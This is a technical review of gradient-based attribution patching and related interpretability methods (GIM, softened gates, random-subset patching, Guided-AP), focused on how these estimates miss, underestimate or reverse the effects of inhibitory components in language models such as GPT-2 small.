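GIM (gradient interaction modifications) estimates the effect of changing several interacting components together, whereas exact patching usually changes only one. Edin and colleagues later revised their paper on GIM and retitled it *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

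The main motivation is redundancy in attention, where interchangeable tokens share a head's attention. These tokens have nearly the same $G$ (the gradient of the metric with respect to an attention weight), so the gradient at each score is close to zero. Each score then looks unimportant even though the head as a whole matters.

GIM makes three changes to backpropagation:

1. It recomputes the attention weights with a temperature of 2, which means halving every score before the softmax, and uses these flatter weights in the slope.
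2. It treats the scale in each normalisation layer as a constant, as RelP does.
3. It halves the gradients at three products: attention weights with values, queries with keys, and the two signals of a gated MLP.

To see what the temperature does, suppose a head splits almost all of its attention equally between two inhibitory tokens, each of which lowers the metric by 3 logits per unit of attention. A third token has no effect on the metric, and its score is 6 lower than theirs. The table shows what happens if a patch lowers the score of one inhibitory token by 12.

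| Quantity | Effect on the metric |
|---|---|
| Exact effect of lowering one score | +0.004 |
| Ordinary gradient for one score | +0.02 |
| Gradient with temperature 2 for one score | +0.43 |
| Exact effect of lowering both scores | +2.98 |

The flatter softmax gives the neutral token more weight, so the values of $G$ no longer agree and the slope grows. The resulting estimate, +0.43, is more than 100 times the actual effect of patching one score. It is more useful than the ordinary gradient for detecting that the two tokens are important together, but the estimates for the two tokens add up to only 29% of the joint effect.

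The temperature also reduces the false negatives that saturation causes. In the two-token head whose gap falls from 8 to −2, it raises the estimate from +0.01 to +0.53. Halving the gradient at the attention-value product and again at the query-key product reduces this to +0.13, or to +0.07 if the derivative also includes the factor of one half from dividing the scores by 2. Both reduced estimates are far larger than the ordinary +0.01, but at most about a twentieth of the exact effect.

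The argument for halving products is the same as in RelP. Suppose a query is $4X$ and a key is $5X$, so their product is $20X^2$. When $X$ falls from 3 to 0, the product falls by 180. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 360, and halving it gives the right answer. But if $X$ falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, and the ordinary gradient's estimate of 120 is closer than the halved estimate of 60. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse for a component that contributes mostly to one of the two inputs.

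GIM doesn't change the slope of SiLU or GELU. For the closed gate that opens from −6 to 4, it halves the ordinary estimate from +0.12 to +0.06, which still has the wrong sign.

### Evidence for GIM

To check that redundant attention occurs in real models, Edin and colleagues looked at the most important 1% of attention weights. They counted a case of redundancy when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of $G$. Every input contained such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. Lowering the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each alone, and the temperature-adjusted gradient approximated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. The cut-offs for counting a case are arbitrary, so the counts don't measure how often redundancy hides an important query or key.

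The researchers tested the three changes separately on token attribution, where the method scores the words of the input. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when whitespace replaces the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency does the same for the lowest-scoring tokens, so lower is better. These are averages of the reported scores over six datasets and five models:

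| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the constant normalisation scale | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |

The softmax change, the new part of the method, contributes little on average. Halving contributes the most, possibly because it changes the relative size of different paths as well as the overall scale. A path through three products shrinks to an eighth of its size, while a direct path is unchanged. Token attribution may also favour halving because a token's embedding often feeds both inputs of a product. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over to circuits because token attribution and circuit analysis rely on the same gradients, but this ablation doesn't test that.

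To find circuits, the GIM paper replaced the gradients in edge attribution patching (EAP) with GIM's and ran the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. GIM had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG on inputs and 0.93 for EAP. It had the best score in 10 of the 11 combinations of task and model. The exception was IOI in GPT-2 small, where exact edge patching scored 2.30 and GIM 2.24. On multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GIM scored 2.47 and exact edge patching 0.85.

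On CMD, which uses absolute scores, GIM did only about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at distinguishing positive from negative effects. The high CPR partly supports this, because it suggests that GIM's circuits leave out inhibitory edges. But the benchmark corrupts many edges at once, so it doesn't show whether GIM's signs match the exact effects of single edges.

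### Why GIM does worse on single heads

Zhang and Wang tested GIM on attention heads, comparing its estimates with the exact effect of patching each head alone. By their measure of error for the five most important heads, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of task and model. These are the IOI results, which avoid the unexplained errors on factual prompts:

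| Model | Error: attribution patching | Error: GIM | Top five heads found: attribution patching | Top five heads found: GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 34.1% | 81.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 54.7% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 25.7% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 24.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 30.6% | 77.6% | 67.6% |

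GIM lowered the error only on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, from 44.1% to 41.4%, but it still found fewer of the top five heads there than attribution patching did. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found 24% of the top five heads, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

Zhang and Wang attribute the conflict to GIM's purpose: it is meant to find faithful circuits made of edges, not to estimate the effects of single components accurately. The important difference is how many components change at once, not whether they are edges or heads. In a first-order method, a head's score is roughly the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges, because the edges share the same change in activation and their gradients add up.

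When a researcher patches one head, the rest of the model can compensate, and the exact effect includes this compensation. Circuit benchmarks corrupt every edge outside the circuit, so redundant components often lose their backups too. The same estimate can therefore look bad in one test and good in the other. In the example above with two inhibitory tokens, the estimate of +0.43 is far from the single effect of +0.004 but closer than the ordinary gradient to the joint effect of +2.98.

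Halving can also cause errors where ordinary gradients are exact. Suppose an inhibitory head lowers the metric by 1 logit entirely by changing the values that a later head copies, without changing that head's attention weights. The path is linear, so attribution patching estimates the effect correctly, but GIM halves it. If the effect passes through two such heads in a row, GIM's estimate is a quarter of the correct size.

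Zhang and Wang's results are not entirely consistent, however. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching, at 2.6% against 4.4% for heads and 31.4% against 35.2% for neurons before the activation. GIM may improve the estimates for typical components but worsen them for the most important heads. Their description of the GIM code mentions only the softmax change. If the code left out the other two changes, the comparison tested only the part of GIM that mattered least in the ablations.

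The per-head results count against GIM by the standard used here, agreement with exact patching. GIM could still help a researcher who suspects that several redundant components suppress an answer. The researcher would have to patch those components together, because exact patching of one at a time would make each look unimportant.

### Softened gates in image models

RelP's estimate for a tightly closed gate stays near zero because $\sigma(g)$ is near zero there. Softening the gate during the backward pass lets a closed unit still receive some gradient. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) does this for image networks while leaving the forward pass unchanged. For ReLU, it replaces the slope's step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve. For SiLU, its general rule is $\sigma(g/\tau)$, which equals RelP's activation rule when the temperature $\tau$ is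 1.

They tested the idea on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, measuring how well each heatmap explains the prediction. Replacing gradients with their backward rule improved scores in 46 of 60 comparisons and worsened them in 7. In the convolutional networks, scores improved in 33 of 40 comparisons. Without softening, their rule is identical to the gradient in those networks, so the gains come from the softened operations, which include ReLU and max-pooling. In the vision transformer, where they left the attention and activation gates unsoftened, scores improved in 13 of 20 comparisons and got worse in 5.

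These results suggest that gradients through closed gates can discard useful information, but they concern pixel heatmaps, not the effects of patching internal components. Satkiewicz and colleagues didn't test language models. They also used a temperature of only 0.6 for ReLU. With a cumulative normal curve, this gives a slope of about 0.05 at a gate signal of −1, but practically zero at −6.

A higher temperature would recover more of the effect in the SwiGLU example. With $\tau = 3$ and no halving, the estimate for opening the gate from −6 to 4 becomes −1.19, almost a third of the exact −3.94. But the same slope applies to a patch that only raises the gate signal to −5, where the estimate is −0.12 and the exact effect is +0.02. The softened rule makes the unit easier to find when the patch opens the gate, but it also assigns a spurious inhibitory effect to some units that stay closed.

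## Using exact patching to find and correct errors

Integrated gradients, second-order terms and modified backward rules still only estimate a component's effect. To learn how wrong an estimate is, a researcher has to patch the component exactly. Researchers usually do this only for the components with the largest estimates, but exactly patching a few others can reveal components that were ranked too low and help correct the remaining estimates.

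### Why the top of the ranking isn't enough

Suppose a researcher has estimates for 10,000 nodes and exactly patches the 500 with the largest absolute values. A false positive among them, a node with a large estimate and almost no effect, can be ruled out with one exact patch. But the saturated inhibitory head from the earlier example, with an estimate of +0.01 and an exact effect of +2.64, might rank 6,000th, so the researcher would not patch it and would miss the error.

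Kramár and colleagues therefore treat false positives as a minor problem, but false negatives as hard to fix without patching every node. Accurate estimates at the top of the list are little evidence against false negatives, because a node with a near-zero gradient rarely ranks that high.

### Patching random sets of nodes

To check the low-ranked nodes, Kramár and colleagues propose patching many of them in each forward pass:

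1. Draw a prompt pair, and put each node into a set with probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Patch every node in the set at once and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat this $m$ times with new sets.
4. For each node $n$, subtract the average change for sets without it from the average change for sets with it:

$$\hat{D}_n = \bar{I}_{n+} - \bar{I}_{n-}$$

If the nodes' effects are additive, the other nodes contribute equally to both averages, so the expected difference between the averages is the node's own effect. The method uses no gradients, so it doesn't miss the effect because of a saturated softmax or a closed gate.

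The difference also contains sampling noise, so the next step is an upper bound on what the ranking could have missed. For a threshold $\theta$, a one-sided Welch's t-test checks whether the data rule out an effect of size $\theta$ or more:

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\hat{D}_n|}{\sqrt{s_{n+}^2/m_{n+} + s_{n-}^2/m_{n-}}}$$

Here $m_{n+}$ and $m_{n-}$ are the numbers of sets with and without the node, and $s_{n+}$ and $s_{n-}$ are the standard deviations of their effects. The bound is the lowest $\theta$ that the test rules out for every node outside the top $K$. The node that is hardest to rule out determines the result, so the test needs no further correction for the number of nodes.

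Suppose there are 100,000 nodes, $p$ is 0.01 and the researcher patches 10,000 sets. Each node is then in about 100 sets. If the effects of the sets have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error of each difference is about 0.05. For a node with an observed difference of 0.08, the 99% bound is 0.08 + 2.36 × 0.05, or about 0.20. The bound for all the nodes is larger. Even if no node had an effect, the largest observed difference would be about 0.23 by chance, which gives a bound of about 0.35. Halving that bound would take 40,000 sets, which is still fewer than the 100,000 passes needed to patch every node. A missed effect of +2.64 would stand out after about 1,000 sets.

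### When the bound can mislead

The bound assumes that the effect of patching a set of nodes is roughly the sum of the nodes' individual effects, and that the effects of the sets are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. The first assumption makes the second plausible on a single prompt pair, because a sum of many small independent contributions is close to normal. Kramár and colleagues found on inspection that normality tended to hold, but note that a bootstrap test may be more reliable, though it needs more compute.

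Having inhibitory and supporting nodes in the same set doesn't bias the result if their effects add. Suppose patching one node raises the metric by 2 and patching another lowers it by 2. Their effects cancel in a set that contains both, but other sets contain only one of them, and averaging over the sets recovers both effects. Cancellation is a bigger problem for another method that Kramár and colleagues tested, which divides the nodes into fixed blocks and searches the blocks with the largest effects first. If these two nodes share a block, their effects cancel and the method doesn't reach either node until late.

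Interactions do bias the random sets. If patching nodes $n$ and $j$ together changes the metric by $\sigma_{nj}$ more than the sum of their separate effects, the expected difference becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{D}_n] = E_n + p\sum_{j\neq n}\sigma_{nj}$$

A small $p$ limits the bias. Kramár and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.03 for $p$ when they used random sets to rank nodes, since larger values consistently did worse. But even at $p = 0.01$, a set drawn from 100,000 nodes contains about 1,000, so the method measures each node's effect in a partly corrupted run.

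This matters for inhibition because an inhibitory node often has an effect only when the signal it suppresses is present. Suppose such a node has an effect of +2.64, but only if 100 other nodes that promote the answer keep their clean values. If a random set includes each node with probability $p = 0.01$, it leaves out all 100 with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and the expected difference is +0.97. At $p = 0.03$, that probability falls to 5% and the expected difference to +0.13. More samples would narrow the bound around these smaller values, but wouldn't move the expected difference closer to +2.64.

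Averaging over prompts can also hide a suppressor. The test bounds the size of a node's average effect, so a node that suppresses the answer on half the prompts and supports it equally on the rest would appear unimportant. In Kramár and colleagues' IOI data, effects of opposite sign frequently cancelled across prompts.

They applied the diagnostic to Pythia-12B, for nodes outside the top 1,024 by AtP\*, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. They plot the bounds as curves without stating values in the text. In the single-prompt example, the diagnostic found the largest remaining false negative reasonably early. In the example with a set of prompts, there was no large false negative, and the bound kept falling as they added samples. The diagnostic takes relatively little compute on a set of prompts because each pass uses one randomly drawn pair. Patching 1,024 nodes on all 120 of their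 IOI pairs would take 122,880 passes.

### Correcting unmeasured estimates on one prompt

An exact patch also reveals the error of the estimate it replaces. Zhang and colleagues use these errors to correct components that they don't patch, in a method called Guided-AP. The error of component $i$ is $e_i = E_i - \hat{E}_i$, and the final estimate is

$$\tilde{E}_i = \begin{cases} E_i & \text{if the component was patched exactly} \\ \hat{E}_i + c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

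On a single prompt, every unmeasured component gets the same correction $c$. With a budget of 256 exact patches per layer, the procedure for MLP neurons is:

1. Estimate the effects of all neurons with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by absolute estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 pilot neurons exactly and take the median of their errors as $c$.
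4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest absolute estimates outside the pilot.
5. Add $c$ to the estimates of all neurons that remain unmeasured.

The verify-more baseline gets the same running time but uses it all on the largest estimates and leaves the rest uncorrected. The table shows how much Guided-AP lowered the mean absolute error compared with this baseline in three layers of each model.

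| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The error was already small before these reductions. In a comparison on 30 groups of Gemma prompts per task, the total relative error fell from 1.29% to 0.95% on IOI, from 1.73% to 1.23% on factual completion and from 0.91% to 0.72% on agreement. Guided-AP also beat the HVP corrections and integrated gradients.

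The time saved depends on the accuracy needed. To reach an average error of 1% on Gemma, verify-more needed 2,416 patches per layer on IOI and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On agreement, verify-more needed only 32 patches and was faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not reach 1% error.

The pilot has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 top-ranked neurons instead, the shift raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it for Gemma on IOI. The median worked better than the mean in all nine. Suppose the errors in a pilot of five neurons are +0.01, +0.02, +0.02, +0.03 and +2.63. The median is +0.02, a sensible correction for a typical neuron, but the one large error raises the mean to +0.54.

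The example shows why this correction does little for missed suppressors. The fifth neuron has a large hidden effect, which the researcher finds because the neuron happened to be in the pilot. A similar neuron outside the pilot would get a correction of +0.02 and stay near the bottom of the ranking. Guided-AP improves the average by removing a small error that many neurons share, but it could give the wrong sign to neurons whose estimates are smaller than the shift. Recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect with both methods, and the results don't separate inhibitory neurons from supporting ones.

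It isn't clear why so many neurons have errors of the same sign. Rounding may contribute, because every exact effect on a prompt subtracts the same clean-run metric, so an error in that number shifts them all equally. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final readout in double precision, Gemma's gains fell to between 10% and 23% with the original corrections, but were 16% to 25% with corrections refitted to the more precise values. Rounding in the readout therefore can't explain most of the gain. The rest of the model still ran in single precision, so rounding in earlier layers could contribute.

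### Learning from errors that recur across prompts

Attribution patching may also make similar errors on the same component across many prompts of one task. In a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another. Guided-AP can therefore use earlier prompts to choose which estimates to check on later ones.

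Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each task, about 32 per prompt, starting with the largest estimates. From these they fitted a prediction of the size of each head's error:

$$\hat{h}_i = \exp\left(\alpha\ln|\hat{E}_i| + \beta_i\right)$$

All heads share the slope $\alpha$, but each has its own $\beta_i$, which stays close to the overall average if the head has few measurements. On each new prompt, Guided-AP patches the 16 to 128 heads with the largest predicted errors. It predicts the absolute size of each error because errors of +1 on one prompt and −1 on the next would average to zero, even though both estimates need checking.

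A researcher who only wants a head's average effect over a dataset can skip the new patches and add the head's mean calibration error to its average estimate. This correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size.

The table's first two results columns compare guided checks with verify-more at the same total compute, projected to 10,000 prompts. The last column compares corrected average effects with uncorrected ones. Negative numbers mean less error.

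| Model and task | 16 checks per prompt | 128 checks per prompt | Average effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, IOI | −12% | −7% | +5% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | +20% | −2% | −75% |
| Qwen3-8B, agreement | −3% | −4% | −19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IOI | +29% | −12% | +52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual | +18% | +2% | −79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | −2% | −3% | −25% |

Correcting averages worked very well on factual completion, but the gains on agreement were not statistically significant. With 16 checks per prompt, guided checks increased the error in three of the six cases. The calibration they require is also only worthwhile in long analyses. For 100 prompts, checking more of the largest estimates was always better.

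Zhang and colleagues think selection bias may explain the failure on IOI in Qwen2.5. They measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may not be typical. Suppose an inhibitory head has an exact effect of +0.3 on every prompt. On half of the prompts its estimate is +0.5, and on the other half its attention is saturated and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is +0.25, close to the exact effect. But a correction calibrated only on the prompts with large estimates would be −0.2, which would lower the average to +0.05.

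A suppressor with a small estimate on every calibration prompt is never measured. Depending on the model and task, the 1,600 measurements covered only 10% to 28% of heads, and the others kept their original averages. Calibration could be most useful for correcting recurring false negatives, but choosing measurements by estimated size leaves them out.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that uses randomised HVPs instead of exact patches to give every head a calibration value. With 128 checks per prompt, its error on factual completion was 31% to 35% lower than that of verify-more. However, the calibration is based on curvature at the clean activation, and that curvature is close to zero for a deeply saturated head.

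### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a model has 10,000 nodes, and 40 of them are strong suppressors whose removal raises the metric by more than 0.5. The researcher doesn't know how many suppressors there are and can run at most 1,000 exact patches on one prompt pair. The researcher patches the 600 nodes with the largest absolute estimates, 300 random nodes from the others that the reliability score flags, and 100 random nodes from those that are neither flagged nor in the top 600.

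| Group | Nodes | Exact patches | Suppressors present | Suppressors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest estimates | 600 | 600 | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged, outside the top 600 | 2,000 | 300 | 8 | 1.2 |
| All other nodes | 7,400 | 100 | 2 | 0.03 |

Patching the nodes with the largest estimates finds most of the suppressors. If four of the 30 have estimates with the wrong sign, the exact patches correct those too, provided that the researcher ranked nodes by absolute value. A list of only the nodes that appear inhibitory would omit those four.

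The flagged group may contain suppressors whose estimated effects are far too small. Head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small shows how this could work. Attribution patching ranks it too low on IOI for a check of the top 20 to find it, but Zhang and Wang report a reliability score of 1.32, well above the flagging threshold of 0.3. Flagged groups can be large, however, and many of their nodes have no important effect. Patching a random sample of flagged nodes lets the researcher estimate how many suppressors remain. Finding one suppressor in 300 patches suggests about seven among the 2,000 flagged nodes, with a 95% upper limit of about 30.

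The random sample of other nodes will probably contain no suppressors. If the researcher patches 100 of these nodes and finds none, they can say with 95% confidence only that the group contains no more than about 220 suppressors. Using the 300 patches meant for flagged nodes on this group instead would lower the limit to about 54, but the flagged nodes offer a better chance of finding a suppressor. The random sample is still useful for measuring typical errors and for checking whether the reliability score misses suppressors. To use the median error as a Guided-AP correction, the researcher would have to draw the pilot sample from all the nodes, because this group excludes nodes with large estimates or high scores.

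In the Gemma experiments, moving a quarter of the patches from top-ranked neurons to a representative pilot reduced accuracy only slightly. With fewer top-ranked neurons checked, the improvement shrank by 0.4 percentage points on factual completion and 1.4 on agreement. Pilots of 32 or 64 patches captured most of the benefit, so a larger random sample mainly helps to limit the number of missed suppressors.

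If the first round finds a suppressor among the flagged nodes, the researcher has a reason to test more flagged nodes. In this example, a full search of the flagged group would take 250 patches for each suppressor found, compared with 3,700 in the unflagged group.

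## How often inhibitory effects are underestimated or reversed

The main accuracy studies of attribution patching report how large its errors are and how well it ranks components. They don't report how often it gets an inhibitory effect wrong, because their figures combine inhibitory and supporting components and mostly leave out signs. The figures still put some limits on how often this happens.

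### Missed, underestimated and reversed effects

Counting the errors requires cut-offs for the ratio of the estimate $\hat{E}$ to the exact effect $E$. The cut-offs in this table are arbitrary, but they separate the three outcomes.

| Outcome | Estimate compared with the exact effect | Error divided by the estimate, $(E-\hat{E})/\hat{E}$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Under 10% of its size, with either sign | Above 9 or below −11 | Saturated two-token head: estimate +0.01, exact +2.64 |
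| Underestimated | Right sign, 10% to 50% of its size | 1 to 9 | Head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small: estimate 0.174, exact 0.765 |
| Reversed | Wrong sign, at least 10% of its size | −11 to −1 | Invented component: estimate +2, exact −2 |

An estimate close to zero counts as missed here even if its sign is wrong. For the closed SwiGLU gate, for example, the estimate was +0.12 and the exact effect was −3.94.

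### The condition for a sign flip

The ratio of the exact effect to the estimate is

$$\frac{E}{\hat{E}} = 1 + \frac{E-\hat{E}}{\hat{E}}$$

This is negative only if the error has the opposite sign to the estimate and is larger than it. The reliability score $\tilde{R}$ approximates the size of the error relative to the estimate, using only the second-order term. Zhang and Wang prove that

$$\frac{|E-\hat{E}|}{|\hat{E}|} \le (1+\alpha)\,\tilde{R}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{L\,\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{3\,|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}$$

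where $\alpha$ is the largest possible remainder divided by the size of the second-order term. A sign flip therefore requires a score above $1/(1+\alpha)$. If the remainder is negligible, the score has to be above 1. If the score is only 0.3, the remainder has to be more than 2.3 times as large as the second-order term. This does happen with large patches. In the three-token attention example, the estimate has the wrong sign and the score is only 0.36, because the remainder is more than 200 times the second-order term.

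A researcher can't easily rule out such a remainder. Zhang and Wang estimated $L$ from second derivatives at the start, middle and end of each patch and checked whether the resulting bound held. In GPT-2 small, the actual remainder exceeded the bound for 17.6% of 2,877 combinations of head and prompt, mostly in the first layer. In Gemma-2-2B, it exceeded the bound for 5% of 4,152 combinations. A low score combined with an estimated $\alpha$ is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the sign is right.

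A score above 1 doesn't prove that the sign is wrong either, because an underestimate can also produce one.

With a threshold of 0.3, Zhang and Wang flagged between 7% and 19% of components in three models. These shares aren't sign-flip rates, because most scores between 0.3 and 1 correspond to moderate errors that leave the sign unchanged. The shares also depend on which components are included. In Pythia-410M, the share was 7% in one sample and 40% in another.

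### Limits from the published errors

This table gives the share of the ten heads with the largest exact effects that are missing from attribution patching's top ten, calculated from the overlaps that Zhang and Wang report. This share is the closest published figure to a rate of missed effects.

| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7% | 50% | Not reported |
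| Pythia-410M | 30% | 38% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | Not reported | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | Not reported | 60% |

These percentages probably overstate how often attribution patching misses a large effect. A head that falls from 10th to 11th place counts as missing, even if its estimate is almost exact. The factual results also include the unexplained gap between exact patching and integrated gradients. And since the ranking ignores signs, the missing heads could all support the answer, all suppress it, or include some of each.

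In the test of the reliability score on 3,600 estimates in Pythia-410M, about 16% of the estimates had a relative error above 50%. Missed, underestimated and reversed effects all have errors that large, so together they can't account for more than about 16% of that sample. The limit for inhibitory components is much weaker. If a fifth of the estimates (720) were for inhibitory components, as many as 80% of those could be among the roughly 580 estimates with large errors.

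The neuron experiments by Zhang and colleagues give a tighter limit, though it applies to the total size of the effects and not to the number of neurons. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, the absolute errors of plain attribution patching added up to 1.5% of the total absolute effect in the tested layers. An estimate that is zero or has the wrong sign is off by at least the size of the exact effect, so neurons with such estimates can account for at most 1.5% of the total. If inhibitory neurons produced 20% of the total, at most 7.5% of the inhibitory effect could be reversed or estimated at zero, but all of it could be if they produced only 1.5%.

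Correlations between estimates and exact effects do use the signs, but it is hard to convert them into a rate. If both quantities followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero, a correlation of $\rho$ would mean that they had opposite signs for this share of components:

$$\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.98 would imply opposite signs for 6% of components, and a correlation of 0.8 would imply 20%. Most of these components would have small effects. A few components often have much larger effects than the rest, so the distribution is far from normal and the formula is only a rough guide.

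Méloux and colleagues measured how EAP scores vary across prompts, but this variation doesn't give a sign-flip rate either, because the exact effect may also change sign between prompts.

Errors may also affect inhibitory and supporting components unequally. Zhang and colleagues found that the errors of many neurons on a prompt have the same sign. Suppose every patch switches a component off and every estimate is 0.02 too low. An inhibitory component with an exact effect of +0.01 would be estimated at −0.01, which has the wrong sign. A supporting component with an exact effect of −0.01 would be estimated at −0.03, which is too large in magnitude but has the right sign. Only inhibitory components would have sign flips, but a sign-error rate that combined both types wouldn't show this.

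### An underestimated head in GPT-2 small

The most detailed published example of a large ranking error is head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Wang compared all 144 heads on 50 IOI prompts.

| Method | Effect of L4H11 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| One HVP step | 0.404 | 12 |

The estimate is 23% of the exact effect, and the HVP correction raises it to 53%. The error is 3.4 times the size of the original estimate. The reliability score of 1.32 flags the head but understates this error.

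How much the error matters in practice depends on how many heads the researcher tests. When Zhang and Wang compared the top 26 heads by each method, attribution patching missed only L4H11. Testing one more head with exact patching would have found it. In the top ten, attribution patching missed two heads.

This is not a case of missed inhibition, because L4H11 supports the correct answer under either of its two published classifications. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, which attends from a repeated token back to its earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues classified it as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The attention pattern in Zhang and Wang's 2026 paper fits the older description better, because it forms a diagonal across the whole prompt, whereas a duplicate-token head would stand out only at repeated tokens. In the IOI circuit,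 both types of head help the model detect which name is repeated.

Zhang and Wang also appear to have swapped the labels of two later heads. They call L10H7 a name mover and L9H9 a negative name mover, but Wang and colleagues found that L9H9 copies the correct name and L10H7 suppresses it. The heads differ in what they write to the residual stream after attending to a name, so attention patterns alone can't distinguish them. On the example prompt, where the answer is "John", L9H9 puts 85% of its attention on that name and L10H7 puts 74%.

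The example doesn't show whether the estimate for L4H11 had the right sign, either. Zhang and Wang averaged absolute scores over prompts to rank heads, and the values for L4H11 are probably such averages. Their heatmap of the 144 heads uses a logarithmic scale, which can't show negative values. Another figure shows each head's score as the area of a circle, which also hides the sign. They call the example representative of a tendency to underestimate heads with large clean activations, but don't report how often this happens.

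### The heads that suppress names

Wang and colleagues identified both L10H7 and L11H10 as negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained in *Copy Suppression* (2023) what L10H7 does on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the prompt, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. In the IOI example, earlier heads promote "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and makes it less likely. This lowers the score on IOI but can improve the model's predictions overall by preventing overconfident copying.

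The outputs of these two heads should be relatively easy to estimate, even though the heads are an obvious place to look for reversed estimates. Both are in the last two of 12 layers, so few nonlinear operations follow them. In the GPT-2 test of the error bound, the median estimate of $L$ fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which suggests that errors beyond the second-order term are small for late heads unless the patch is very large.

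Saturation may not be a problem at their queries and keys either, at least on some prompts. On one prompt, L10H7 puts 74% of its attention on one name. The softmax is still steep there, with a slope of 0.19 compared with a maximum of 0.25. If a patch to that name's key lowered the attention gap by 4, the attention weight would fall by 0.69, and the linear estimate would be 0.77. The estimate would be 11% too high, but it would not miss the effect. The head could still be saturated on other prompts.

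Copy suppression is more likely to cause errors for the components that trigger it. A name mover raises the correct name's logit directly but also gives L10H7 something to suppress, so its direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, which is the condition that causes cancellation errors. Edin and colleagues cite several studies in which suppression heads became less active after researchers removed the earlier layers they respond to. A component that lowers the answer's logit only by changing L10H7's query would test missed inhibition better than L10H7 itself, because the component's estimated effect depends on the gradient through the softmax.

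Syed and colleagues compare signed values for one inhibitory component, the edge in their docstring model. The estimate had the right sign but was too large. Because they chose this edge for its large score, it is very weak evidence of how often the effects of inhibitory edges are underestimated or reversed.

### How scoring hides suppressors

Most accuracy tests take absolute values at some stage, which hides sign flips. Zhang and Wang calculate Kendall's $\tau$ from average absolute scores, so their result would be the same if every estimate had the wrong sign.

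On a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value at different stages for exact effects and estimates:

$$c = \left|\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} E_p\right|, \qquad \hat{c} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left|\hat{E}_p\right|$$

Here $P$ is the number of prompt pairs. The estimated score averages the absolute estimates so that positive and negative estimates are less likely to cancel and hide an important node. But the two scores can then disagree even if every estimate is exact. If switching off a head raises the metric by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, its exact score is 0 and its estimated score is 0.5. The head then looks like a false positive, although it suppresses the answer on half the prompts.

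Averaging also hides suppressors that act on only a few prompts. Kramár and colleagues observed a few nodes that had a real effect only on particular prompts, such as those with a certain name. Their IOI set uses six names in 120 prompt pairs. A node that suppressed only one of those names, and only when it was the correct answer, would have an average effect one sixth the size of its effect on the prompts where it acts.

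Averaging signed estimates can hide sign errors on individual prompts, or let one bad estimate reverse the sign of the average. Suppose an inhibitory component has an exact effect of +0.3 on each of ten prompts. If the estimate is +1.0 on six prompts and −0.2 on four, the average is +0.52, which has the right sign even though 40% of the estimates are reversed. If the estimate is +0.3 on nine prompts and −3.5 on the tenth, the average is −0.08, which has the wrong sign.

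The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has two metrics, CPR and CMD. For CPR, it adds edges in order of signed score, starting with those that appear to raise performance the most. This order leaves a correctly identified suppressor out of all but the largest circuits. For CMD, it adds the edges with the largest absolute scores first.

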